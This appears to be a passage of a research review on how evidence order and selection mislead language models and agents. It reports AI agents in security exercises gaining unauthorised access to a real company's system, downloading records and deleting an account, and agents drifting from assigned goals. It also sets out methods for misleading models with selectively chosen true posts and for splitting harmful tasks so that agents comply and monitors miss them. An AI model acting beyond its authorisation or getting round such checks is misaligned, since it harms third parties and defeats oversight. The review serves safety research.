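If the six tosses are a random sample, each head multiplies the odds that the coin is weighted by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, so six heads multiply them by about 17. If the sender searched the 20 tosses for six heads to show, we learn only that there were at least six. That is almost certain with the weighted coin, but it also has a 97.9% chance with a fair one, so the odds barely change. If the sender showed every head, the other 14 tosses were tails, which is overwhelming evidence that the coin is fair.

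A reader who wrongly assumes a random sample overestimates the evidence by about 12 decibans. The largest position bias that Igoe and colleagues measured was about 1 deciban. Order has no effect in the coin example, because six heads look the same in any order.

### Selective disclosure and paltering

The last row of the table follows the logic of selective disclosure in economist Paul Milgrom's 1981 paper *Good News and Bad News*. In a simple version, a seller knows how good a product is and can either prove it or stay silent, but cannot lie. Sellers of the best products will prove their quality. Buyers should then expect less of anyone who stays silent, which gives sellers of the next-best products a reason to speak up too. This continues until only sellers of the worst products have nothing to gain from speaking, and buyers correctly infer from a seller's silence that the product is among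 the worst.

The argument works only if buyers know that the seller has the information and wants to make a sale. A model reading a social media feed often has no information about who chose the posts or what they left out, and several accounts that look independent may belong to one person. The model may therefore treat a hand-picked set of posts as a fair sample.

Psychologists use the term "paltering" for creating a misleading impression with true statements. *JANUS* (2026), which examines how language models distort factual material, cites 2017 research by Rogers and colleagues on how people palter strategically.

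Language models can also mislead people with true statements. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a model argued for conspiracy theories under an instruction to use only true statements. People's belief in the theories still rose by 8%, though this rise was about two-thirds smaller than in earlier experiments without the restriction. When the model complied with its instructions, the effect was 64% of its usual size.

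### Defining the attack

In an evidence-sequencing attack, the model reads the misleading material. A group at the University of Liverpool has tested such attacks in three studies. *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) appeared in January. In November, Hu and colleagues published a fuller analysis of the same attack with truthful social media posts, and *VisualMontage* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended it to images.

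The November study of text defines a successful attack by three conditions. Let E be the evidence the attacker selects, F the sequence of posts made from it, and h the target claim:

every post in F is true

E does not establish h

the model accepts h after reading F

Evidence "establishes" a claim here only if it guarantees that the claim is true. A forced warehouse door might make a burglary 80% likely without establishing that one happened. The definition therefore covers some claims that the evidence makes likely, and even some that are true. The January study instead required the evidence to make a fabricated claim more believable than the truth. The image study requires a claim that the source material contradicts, and limits how much any single post may raise belief in it.

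Hu and colleagues call the underlying failure "narrative overfitting". The model links true fragments into a story, then treats the links it added as if someone had reported them.

### The "first victim" example

One target was the false claim that Ahmed Merabet, a police officer, was the first victim of the 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo. The attackers had already killed people inside the building. The model read seven posts. The early ones described the start of the attack and placed Merabet outside, and the later ones mentioned the hashtag #JeSuisAhmed and reported his death. No post gave the order of the deaths, but the model inferred that Merabet had died first, with a stated confidence of 0.92. It accepted the claim in all five runs.

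Selection, wording and order may all have contributed. The feed left out the earlier deaths. According to the January study, the feed also described Merabet as "the first to confront the attackers", which is easy to confuse with being the first to die. Merabet also appeared near the top of the feed, which could suggest an early death. Inferring the order of events from the order of posts is reasonable when there is no better clue, but an attacker can exploit that inference.

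To build each feed, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini play three roles. A Writer chose true material about the event and drafted a narrative that favoured the target claim. An Editor divided the narrative into short posts and arranged them. A Director checked the posts against the sources, judged how persuasive they were, and asked for revisions. The finished posts appeared under different simulated accounts.

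The researchers took their idea from the Kuleshov effect in film editing, where viewers see different emotions in the same neutral face depending on the images around it. So they expected the arrangement of posts to matter as well as their content.

### How often models accepted the claims

The team took its material from Twitter conversations about six events: the Charlie Hebdo attack, the Sydney siege, the Ferguson protests, the Ottawa shooting, the Germanwings crash, and Vladimir Putin's disappearance from public view. They report 1,090 target claims and 4,950 pieces of true evidence. The researchers first gave each model the feed without the target claim and asked for a conclusion and a confidence level. They then showed it the target claim and asked whether the feed supported it. They ran this procedure five times per claim with each of 14 models.

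The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model accepted the target. The last column counts only runs in which the model had also given its own conclusion a confidence of at least 0.8. The DeepSeek-R1 models are small versions trained to reason at length.

| Model | All six events | Charlie Hebdo | Charlie Hebdo, high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.5 | 94.8 | 69.0 |
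| GPT-4.1-nano | 85.5 | 81.7 | 66.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83.1 | 81.7 | 67.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 79.2 | 74.9 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.4 | 79.4 | 66.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 76.8 | 77.0 | 64.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 76.7 | 76.9 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 79.9 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 71.9 | 71.4 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 71.6 | 71.0 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.1 | 67.8 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.9 | 77.1 | 73.7 |
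| Qwen2.5 3B | 55.4 | 54.7 | 51.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 42.4 | 52.6 | 20.6 |

Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the targets. GPT-4.1-mini wrote all the feeds, but they worked on models from four developers. Acceptance also varied by event, with Claude 4.5 Haiku accepting 63.6% of the claims about the Germanwings crash but only 16.7% of those about Putin. Both text studies report these same acceptance rates, so the November study extends the January one but does not replicate it.

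The high-confidence figures are hard to interpret because they combine a model's confidence in its own summary with its later verdict on the target. A model could be rightly confident in a sensible summary and then accept the target with some doubt.

As a control in the November study, Hu and colleagues asked three small models about 158 of the claims without any posts. The models judged only 6 to 20% of them true, compared with 57 to 89% when they saw the posts. Replacing the real names in a feed with invented ones changed these rates by no more than about one percentage point, so familiarity with the people and places explains little. When the team had new feeds written from evidence with invented names, the rates fell to between 37 and 64%, so the particular account a feed gives seems to matter a great deal.

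### How many claims were there, and were they false?

The number 1,090 probably counts Twitter threads rather than distinct claims. The threads come from PHEME, a collection of rumours that journalists labelled as true, false or unverified. *All-in-one* (Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga, 2018) gives label counts for each event, and for these six events they add up to 402 false threads and 688 unverified ones, or exactly 1,090. Many threads can repeat the same rumour, and the November study counts 158 claims after removing duplicates.

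The acceptance rates also fit the smaller number. For the Putin event, ten of the 14 models have rates that are multiples of one thirtieth, as six claims with five runs each would produce. The 126 claims that the studies report for this event would be very unlikely to produce this pattern. If the results are based on 158 claims, the margin of error on a typical model's overall rate is about 7 percentage points instead of 3. The overall finding would still hold, but small differences between models would be unreliable.

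A second problem is that 63% of the threads were labelled unverified, and an unverified rumour may turn out to be true. In the Ferguson material, 266 of 274 threads had this label. One target claim there was that the police were leading a smear campaign against Michael Brown, the man an officer had shot, which is partly a judgment about motives. The text studies therefore show that models often accept claims that the evidence doesn't establish, but they are weaker evidence of how often those claims were false.

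The models also had to answer either "true" or "false". A reader who thinks a claim is 60% likely would choose "true" every time, so a high acceptance rate is compatible with a lot of doubt. The question may also have encouraged "true" answers, since a feed can support a claim without establishing it. In one published example, the feed mentioned reports that the Ottawa gunman had converted to Islam, and the target claim was that he was a convert, which requires only a small inference. In a later test, Hu and colleagues allowed "uncertain" as an answer but also added warnings from a monitoring system, so the effect of the extra option alone is unknown.

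### Newer models and claims known to be false

The image study avoids some of these problems. Hu and colleagues took frames from 61 videos, including public-safety recordings, news clips and short films, and wrote 544 claims that the videos contradict. For example, a feed might include one photograph of residents waiting and another of a rescue boat leaving, but omit the evacuation in between, so that the boat seems to have abandoned them. Each feed contained 5 to 12 items, usually with accurate captions. The acceptance rates count abstentions as non-acceptance.

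They compared the finished feeds with three controls. In one, the model saw only the claim. In the other two, it saw frames sampled from the whole video, either in their original order or shuffled. The table shows the percentage of runs in which models accepted the false claim.

| Model | Claim only | Sampled frames in order | Sampled frames shuffled | Attacker's feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.8 | 14.6 | 15.4 | 70.4 |
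| GPT-6 Luna | 0.4 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 66.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 63.8 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.4 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 62.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.1 | 11.2 | 11.8 | 60.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.6 | 6.7 | 7.1 | 48.6 |
| Mean of these six | 0.5 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 61.9 |
| Mean of six open models | 1.9 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 68.7 |

This is the best evidence that true material can lead recent models to false beliefs. The models almost never accepted the claims on their own, and rarely after seeing a neutral sample of the video. With the attacker's feeds, they accepted more than half of the claims in every subject area, from 55.3% for industrial operations to 72.7% for emergency response.

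This result depends on the feeds being as truthful as the researchers intended. Claude Haiku 5.5 audited them and passed 92.65% on accuracy and on the limited influence of each post. Counting only acceptances from the feeds that passed lowers the average for the six commercial models from 61.9% to 56.9%. But the feeds also misled Claude Haiku 5.5, so it may have missed some misleading captions.

### Separating order from selection

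In the image study, order alone had almost no effect when the frames were unselected. Shuffling the sampled frames changed the average acceptance rate by 0.3 points for the commercial models and 0.6 for the open ones, and no model's rate changed by more than 1.8 points. But the attacker's feed raised acceptance by 54 points for the commercial models compared with frames in their original order.

Order could still matter in a feed that an attacker has selected. A neutral sample of frames probably includes some that contradict the claim, whatever their order. Once the attacker has removed those, the sequence of the remaining images may be the main clue to what happened. Hu and colleagues report a measure called "support order gain", but they calculate it by comparing the attacker's feed with shuffled frames from the whole video. The measure therefore includes the effect of selection, which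 probably accounts for most of the gain.

The wording of the captions seems to have contributed little. In a test of GPT-5.6 Luna on aerospace videos, the acceptance rate was 63.7% with the full feed, 61.1% when neutral captions replaced the attacker's, and 72.1% when all text was removed. Accurate captions may limit the false connections a model would otherwise draw from the images. The test used only 38 claims, so the small difference between the attacker's captions and the neutral ones could be due to chance.

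The text studies test the role that arranged the posts more directly. On the Charlie Hebdo material, the researchers removed one part of the procedure at a time.

| Procedure | Accepted (%) | Accepted with high confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete procedure | 77.0 | 64.9 |
| Without the Editor's sequencing | 69.7 | 52.5 |
| Without the Director's revisions | 63.5 | 48.0 |
| One agent doing everything | 26.8 | 16.6 |

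Because removing the Editor caused a 7.3-point drop, the January study concluded that strategic ordering makes the attack stronger. But besides reordering posts, the Editor also rewrote the account as short posts and revised them over several rounds with the Director's feedback. Removing it took away all of this work, and the Writer's draft still had an order of its own. The 7.3 points could therefore overstate or understate the effect of order. The November study is more careful and says that these comparisons measure complete procedures.

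The 7.3-point drop could also be due to chance. The test probably used only DeepSeek-R1 14B, because the figures for the complete procedure are identical to that model's in the main results. The test's percentages suggest about 175 runs per procedure, which would make the drop a difference of about 13 runs.

The much larger drop to 26.8% came from having one agent select, write and arrange everything from a single prompt. This shows that a more elaborate process can produce far more persuasive feeds, but not which part matters. The size of the drop also varies. In the image study, using a single agent lowered acceptance from 63.7% to 48.5%.

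A pure shuffle would settle how much order contributes. Researchers would take the finished feeds, keep every post exactly as it is, and change only the order:

effect of order = acceptance in the attacker's order − average acceptance in random orders

effect of selection = average acceptance of the chosen posts in random orders − average acceptance of randomly picked posts in random orders

They would also need a control that keeps the ordering the same, and they would have to decide how to handle timestamps. A careful reader could use the original timestamps to undo the shuffle, but changing them to match the new positions would also change when events appear to have happened.

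Neither text study includes such a test, even in the November study's extended data. That study compared carefully chosen fragments with randomly chosen ones in artificial worlds, but it measured how much a model's reactions varied between posts, not how often it accepted the claim. The evidence so far suggests that these attacks succeed mostly because of selection. Order may add several percentage points or nothing.

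### Single posts and longer feeds

A misleading feed could owe its effect to one very suggestive post. To check this, Hu and colleagues used 223 feeds covering 37 claims, and six open models with up to 14 billion parameters. For each post, they measured the belief pull, which is how much the post alone changes the log-odds that the model will answer "true":

belief pull = log-odds after reading only this post − log-odds with no posts

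They then removed either the post with the strongest pull or a random other post from the full feed. On average, removing the strongest post lowered the log-odds by 11.9 decibans more than removing a random one, which is enough to take a belief from 90% to 37%. The difference ranged from 0.3 decibans for the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model to 33.5 for Qwen2.5 14B, so the average describes few of the models well.

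Removing the strongest post changed the verdict from true to false in 15.5% of the feeds, compared with 4.8% for removing a random post. The models had accepted about 60% of the original feeds, so roughly a quarter of the acceptances disappeared. This suggests that most did not depend on a single post. However, the researchers chose these feeds because they had misled another model, so the results may differ for typical feeds.

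Each model's strongest post had little effect when the team inserted it into ordinary reports about the same event. Belief in the claim rose by 0.3 decibans on average, and the interval included zero. A post's influence therefore depends on what surrounds it. This fits the idea that models build a story from several pieces, but the experiment changed the surrounding content as well as its order, so it doesn't show that order matters.

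An influential post isn't necessarily misleading either. In artificial worlds where the posts did establish the target claim, three models accepted it 96 to 100% of the time. Their reactions to individual posts varied about as much as in misleading feeds, or more.

Adding posts doesn't always help the attacker. In the January study, GPT-4.1-mini accepted the most Charlie Hebdo claims when the feed had 11 to 15 posts, and fewer when it had 16 to 20. The study suggests that longer feeds are more likely to contain contradictions. But the feeds of different lengths had different content, so length may not be the cause.

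In the image study, such a peak can mislead because it leaves out failed attempts to produce a feed. Feeds of 15 images had the highest acceptance rate, at 72.5%, compared with 64.9% for feeds of six. But the attacker's system finished a 15-image feed in fewer than a quarter of its attempts. If failed attempts are included and only feeds that passed the audit can count as successes, the success rate was 9.9% for 15 images and 33.9% for six.

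### Votes and model judges

Taking a majority vote across several runs of a model didn't solve the problem. Hu and colleagues counted a claim as accepted if at least three of a model's five runs accepted it. Across the four model families, majorities accepted 59.6 to 75.0% of the claims.

We should expect this when most runs make the same mistake. Suppose each run has a 74% chance of accepting a false claim. If the runs were independent, a majority of five would accept it 89% of the time, so voting would increase the error rate. Voting removes only errors that a minority of runs make. Since every run read the same feed, five matching answers are not five independent pieces of evidence.

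A model judge did slightly better. It received the original posts and the five reports, including their reasoning and confidence, and accepted 57.7 to 69.5% of the claims. The judge was DeepSeek-R1 14B, which had accepted 76.8% of the claims as an ordinary reader, so it was a weak choice for catching this kind of error. A stronger judge might have done much better.

In the image study, the best combination of model and judge reduced acceptance to 35.3%, while the worst left it at 76.7%. A judge can also introduce new errors. In a test on emergency-response videos, a judge that saw only the feed accepted 42.1% of the claims that the first model had rejected. Giving the judge the first model's confidence and reasons along with its verdict lowered acceptance slightly but raised the share of high-confidence acceptances from 30.6% to 68.1%, which suggests that a persuasive explanation of a mistake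 can make the next model more certain of it.

None of these reviewers could look outside the feed. Reading the same posts more carefully can reveal that a claim is unproven, but it can't recover facts that an attacker left out.

### Does reasoning make models easier to mislead?

The January study argues that better reasoning makes models more vulnerable because they do more to connect the fragments. Its direct evidence comes from two small models tested on the Charlie Hebdo claims. When the models were asked to reason step by step, acceptance rose from 67.8% to 70.9% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 77.0% to 81.7% for DeepSeek-R1 7B. The November study corrects DeepSeek's starting figure to 74.9%, which makes its increase 6.8 points instead of 4.7. With about 175 runs per condition, either increase could be due to chance.

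The study also compares model families. DeepSeek-R1 7B accepted claims at a rate 12.1 points higher than Qwen2.5 7B, and the gap was 4.9 points in the same direction for the 14-billion-parameter versions. These differences are larger, but the two families were trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause.

Among the commercial models, the more capable ones were generally harder to mislead. GPT-4.1 accepted fewer false claims than GPT-4.1-mini, which accepted fewer than GPT-4.1-nano, and each new generation of Claude Haiku accepted fewer than the last. This pattern makes it doubtful that more capable models are more vulnerable in general, although capability isn't the same as extended reasoning. In the image study, size made little difference among the open Qwen models, which accepted 76 to 79% of the false claims at 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters.

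*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar claim about reasoning, based on tests with fabricated evidence. It singles out Qwen-turbo, a reasoning model, as especially susceptible. But on the paper's hardest claims, Qwen-turbo gave an average belief score of 4.05 out of 5, while GPT-3.5-turbo, a much older model without extended reasoning, gave 4.07.

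## Can harmless-looking steps lead to an unsafe action?

Suppose a rule lets an AI agent change a setting by up to 5 units at a time. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, using software tools and reading the results, so one task can take it hundreds of steps. If the agent takes ten steps of 4 units in the same direction, every step complies with the rule, but the setting ends up 40 units from where it started. The rule compares each setting only with the one before it:

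|new setting − previous setting| ≤ 5

A second rule could limit the distance from the starting point:

|new setting − original setting| ≤ 10

This would stop the agent at its third step, which would take the total to 12.

Evidence about a user's purpose can build up in the same way. Suppose a monitor, a separate system that watches for misuse, initially assigns a 1% probability to a task being harmful, and each of ten steps adds 2 decibans of independent evidence of harm. A monitor that judges each step alone never goes above 1.6%, while one that adds up the evidence reaches 50%. Shuffling the steps changes neither result, so this is a failure to combine evidence rather than an order effect.

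A monitor can have access to the earlier steps and still fail to recognize that together they are unsafe. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes an experiment by Hills and colleagues in which an agent spread a hidden task across many code changes. Only a monitor that tracked how suspicion built up caught the task, while those that simply received more history missed it.

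### Gradual escalation

In gradual escalation, a user starts with harmless requests and moves towards something the model would probably refuse if asked directly. The model's context includes the whole conversation, which is enough information to detect the change.

Several evaluations have found that models are less safe in conversations than on single questions. *SafeMT* (2025), a test of models that read both images and text, reports that harmful responses became more common as dialogues grew to eight turns. For ten models, the largest increase came between a single prompt and a two-turn dialogue, which means that much of the change wasn't gradual. Reminding the models of their safety policies during the conversation helped.

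*TAF-MED* (2026) tested how models respond to users who say they intend to treat themselves. Across 4,000 conversations, the share of replies with unsafe medical guidance rose from 26.4% at the first turn to 63.0% at the second, then fell to 53.1% at the third. When the first reply was safe, the chance of an unsafe second reply ranged from 21.5% to 79.9% depending on the kind of follow-up question. The risk therefore seems to depend heavily on what the user says next, and the number of turns alone is a poor guide to it.

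A model's score on single questions only roughly predicts its safety in conversation. In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), model rankings on single questions and in conversations had a correlation of 0.73. GLM-4-32B ranked sixth on single questions and first in conversations, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth.

There is also evidence that spreading a task over many turns doesn't by itself make models refuse less often. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared eight models on AgentHarm, a collection of harmful tasks for agents. Refusal rates in a single turn and over a full multi-turn run differed by 6.3 percentage points on average. Four models refused more often in the multi-turn runs and four less often. The comparison is rough because the two evaluations were built separately.

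Multi-turn tests can also give the user more attempts. *MT-JailBench* (2026) warns that a higher success rate may come from the extra attempts rather than the sequence of messages. None of these evaluations rearranged the same messages, so they don't show whether a gradual order makes a model more likely to comply. To test that, researchers would have to end every conversation with the same request and shuffle only the earlier messages.

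### Tasks split into innocuous parts

Pramod and colleagues define a split task as a set of requests that together achieve a harmful goal, although none of them achieves it alone. The requests don't have to escalate to meet this definition.

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, gave seven agents 253 harmful tasks, in areas such as data theft and financial crime, both whole and split into parts. They cleared the conversation between parts, so the agents never saw two parts together. Six of the agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88.3 to 96.4% of the whole tasks but only 5.5 to 16.6% of the split ones. They fully completed at most 2.8% of the whole tasks but 42.7 to 68.3% of the split ones. The seventh agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused only 23.8% of the tasks even when they were whole.

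The drop in refusals is more striking because the agents had more chances to refuse the split versions. The tasks had six parts on average, and refusing any one part counted as refusing the whole task. When the agents failed to finish a split task, they had usually made a mistake in carrying it out.

Missing context explains this result better than order does. The agents could see the changes earlier parts had made to files and records, but not the requests behind them. Three safety classifiers that also saw each part alone labelled about 97% of the parts harmless. The agents' judgments of the individual parts were therefore mostly reasonable, and reading a single part more carefully would not have revealed the purpose.

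Agents may also miss a task's harmful purpose when all the parts are in one conversation. *Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turned single harmful tasks into multi-turn ones for agents that use tools. When Kothamasu and colleagues ran agents on that benchmark, the agents refused 20.3–54.5% of the whole tasks but 7.4–24.4% of the multi-turn versions. If the agents kept the earlier turns in their context, as the multi-turn design implies, missing context can't fully explain the drop.

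Monitors can detect many harmful split tasks but have trouble raising the alarm at the right time. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitoring set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts. Those that judged the agent's actions scored 0.95 at distinguishing harmful split tasks from harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance. But all the monitors were poor at raising their first alarm inside the "harm window", which runs from the agent's first commitment to anything harmful until it carries out the overall goal. An earlier alarm could interrupt legitimate work, and a later one may come after the damage.

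### An agent that took a real company for part of an exercise

A series of plausible steps can also lead to an unsafe action when nobody is concealing anything. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and find hidden information. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the prompts listed which systems were in scope.

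In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 actions without success, it looked for anything else belonging to the company and found a real business with a nearly identical name. It downloaded user records, deleted an account and continued until the system stopped responding. The same business was mistaken for the target in four separate runs.

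The model correctly treated the business as real, but assumed it was part of the exercise because they shared a name and the site was reachable from the exercise network. Both cues were accurate but weak evidence of permission. Unrelated companies can have similar names, and a network with an open internet connection can reach any public website. The prompt made the second cue look stronger because it indicated that there was no internet access, in which case a reachable site would seem to belong to the exercise. Reaching the site could also mean that the prompt was wrong, but the model almost never tested its assumption that the business was part of the exercise.

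Nobody with authority over the business's system had permitted the attack, and that should have settled the matter. When Anthropic replayed key moments, the model's reasoning included questions about ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of the reruns. When asked directly whether it was authorised, the model answered yes 75% of the time. But when asked who had granted the authorisation, and whether it covered a real company's live system, it answered every time that it did not have permission.

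Anthropic also added information to the transcript and reran the model. The table shows the percentage of reruns in which the model still acted against the business's system.

| Information added | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned the system or tried to bypass access controls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9 | 20.8 | 69 |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | 50.0 | 16.7 | 67 |
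| A notice on the system prohibiting access | 20.8 | 2.1 | 23 |
| A firm message from the user prohibiting access | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Information about permission made a large difference, while more evidence that the business was real made almost none. The experiment varied what the model was told, not the order, so it suggests that a missing authorisation check was the main cause.

### When context makes judgment worse

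Split tasks are a reason to review the whole sequence of steps, but context can also distort how a model reads each piece of evidence. In another of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly describing the internet as a simulation. In July 2026, Anthropic attributed the incidents it had found by then largely to such mistaken beliefs. Its September assessment concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

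Anthropic showed each tool result from the run to a separate copy of the model, without the surrounding context. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly described new evidence as coming from real systems in only 1% of its actions. This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the copies had to judge whether the results were real, while the original model often didn't address this. But in 72% of its actions, the original model described the results as part of a simulation.

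Replays of the same incident provide direct evidence that order matters. Anthropic added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. When the reminder was the last thing in the context, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays. The rate fell to 55% with one turn of activity after the reminder, 45% with two, and 40% with three.

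This looks like strong recency, since the reminder had the same wording each time. However, when the reminder came earlier, the transcript also showed the model reading it and carrying on regardless. The model may have been continuing that pattern, as models do with worked examples in a prompt. Replacing the intervening turns with unrelated activity would help separate the two explanations.

An agent can make its own situation riskier without an attacker. *State-Induced Risk Amplification of AI Agents* proposes the general hypothesis that an agent's actions lead to states that make further risky actions more likely.

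In a simulated version of the exercise, Anthropic's newer models took severely harmful actions in fewer runs. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one such action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this test.

### Moving away from an assigned goal

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart from the goal in its instructions over time. According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), it is hard to detect because it "emerges gradually from locally plausible actions".

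In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) found some drift in every agent they tested, including in contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated their stock-trading simulation with newer models. The agent's instructions were to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders pressed it to reduce emissions. The two goals required different investments, so the researchers could measure drift from the agent's holdings:

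drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that serve the goal − money in stocks that oppose it) / total budget

Drift ranges from 0 (full adherence to the goal) to 1 (complete abandonment). An agent with 80% of its budget in profit-maximising stocks and 20% in the others has a drift of 0.2.

Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted from its assigned goal, but the newer models showed little or no drift. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally increased it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

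Some of this measured drift may come from failing to undo earlier decisions. The new agent took over a portfolio as well as a conversation, so it had to sell existing holdings to bring its score back to zero. In a related test, several models invested new money correctly but didn't sell the old stocks. This was still an error, because the instructions required them to use the whole budget, but it isn't the same as forgetting the goal.

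Menon and colleagues also changed an agent's goal after 15 steps by editing its original instructions, which put the new goal at the start of the context, before 15 steps of work towards the old one. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the version of Sonnet with extended reasoning usually switched. Anthropic's result with the scope reminder suggests that repeating the new goal at the end of the context might have helped, but Menon and colleagues didn't test whether the goal's position mattered.

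Long tasks don't always cause drift. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had agents build browser games in runs averaging about 1,000 model calls. Another model reviewed a sample of the agents' actions and judged that 96 to 100% still served the task. On the largest games, GPT-6.1 Sol followed its initial plan less closely near the end, but nearly all of the unplanned work served the goal.

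The game-building test was easier than the trading simulation in that no one pressed the agents towards a competing goal and they had no record of another agent's drift to continue. But their software compressed the earlier context several times during each run. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, warns that such compression can silently erase material and contribute to drift. The agents still kept working on the assigned game.

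## What makes a model's answer independent of order?

The easiest way to get the same answer for every arrangement of the documents is to sort them, for example by title, before giving them to the model. Sorting takes almost no computation, but it doesn't remove the model's position bias. A model that favours the first document will now favour the one whose title comes first alphabetically, and an attacker who knows the sorting rule can choose a title that puts their document first.

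To remove the influence of position, developers can combine the model's answers from several document orders, change how it processes the documents, or train it to respond consistently across orders.

### Combining answers from several orders

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Found in the Middle*, describe a method for ranking tasks, such as sorting search results by relevance. They call it permutation self-consistency:

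1. Shuffle the list several times, keeping the instructions the same.
2. Have the model rank each shuffled list.
3. Choose the ranking that disagrees least with all the model's rankings, counting one disagreement for each pair of items that appears in opposite orders.

With 20 shuffles, the correlation between GPT-4's ranking of arithmetic expressions and the correct ranking rose from 0.835 to 0.896. On average across the tests, five shuffles gave about two thirds of the improvement. The models tested are obsolete, but the method works with any model because it needs only their outputs.

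Tang and colleagues proved that the combined ranking approaches the correct one if each individual ranking gets some pairs right and the remaining errors are random. Position bias can make those errors non-random by causing the same mistake in most input orders.

Suppose a model must say when a museum closes, and it always takes its answer from the first document. The museum's own notice gives five o'clock, and two outdated guidebooks give six. The three documents have six possible orders, so a majority vote across every order takes six calls. The notice comes first in two orders and a guidebook in four, so the vote is four to two for the wrong answer. A single random order would give the right answer a third of the time, but the vote is always wrong because it in effect counts documents without regard to their quality.

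Averaging probabilities can sometimes produce the right answer in such a case. If the model gives "five o'clock" a probability of 95% when the notice comes first and 35% otherwise, the average over the six orders is 55%, which favours the right answer. This works only if the model is more confident when it is right.

Running every order also quickly becomes impractical, since 20 documents would need more than two quintillion calls. Sampling orders requires fewer calls, but different samples can produce different answers.

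With two items, such as a pair of answers that a model is judging, two calls cover both orders. But if the verdict changes after the swap, the vote is tied, and breaking ties at random gives the same expected accuracy as running one random order. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) reports results consistent with this. On questions with two options, a fine-tuned Gemma 2B scored 84.1% with or without voting. On ARC-Challenge, whose science questions mostly have four options, voting raised accuracy from 55.2% to 58.9%. Swapping two answers is mainly useful for revealing an unreliable verdict, which a developer can then record as a tie or send to a person.

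### What Facet-Probe found about cheap fixes

In their Facet-Probe audit, Paruchuri and colleagues compared several ways of using extra calls. The table shows average accuracy over 26 combinations of model, material and dataset.

| Procedure | Calls | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One order | 1 | 62.9 |
| Two orders, answering only if they agree | 2 | 64.8 |
| Majority of three orders | 3 | 64.8 |
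| Majority of six orders | 6 | 64.0 |

Six calls did no better than three, though differences this small may be due to chance. Even always picking the best of the six orders for each question would have reached only 67.4%, so voting could not have gained much.

The two-order figure covers only the questions the model answered, about 80% of the total. If the unanswered questions count as wrong, the figure falls to about 59%, so the procedure makes sense only if someone deals with those questions. On text tasks, two orders caught 47 to 80% of the questions whose answers changed across six orders.

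The team also tested changes to the prompt on the two Gemini models. The most successful change had the model rewrite the evidence in a standard form and then answer from the rewritten version. On medical questions with shuffled evidence, this lowered Gemini-Pro 3.1's flip rate from 30% to 18%, but Gemini-Flash 3's rose from 26% to 30%. On mathematics problems with images, the flip rates stayed at 29% for Pro and 35% for Flash.

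Paruchuri and colleagues conclude that the improvement on text did not transfer to visual reasoning, but the image test shuffled the answer options, whereas the medical test shuffled the evidence. Rewriting the evidence also had almost no effect on text questions with shuffled options, although their flip rates were already 10% or less. What is shuffled may therefore matter as much as whether the question includes images. Each test used only 50 or 100 questions.

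Combining fixes could make answers less consistent. Adding a step in which the model reconciled several attempts raised Pro's flip rate on the medical questions from 18% back to 29%, and Flash's from 30% to 40%. Raising Pro's reasoning limit from about 1,000 tokens to 24,000 cut its flip rate on the medical questions from 41% to 28%, but made little difference on easier exam questions.

### Processing the items as a set

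A prompt can't guarantee that order won't matter, because the model still reads the items in sequence. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) introduces Set-Based Prompting, which instead changes the two parts of a transformer that carry information about order: the position encoding and the attention mask.

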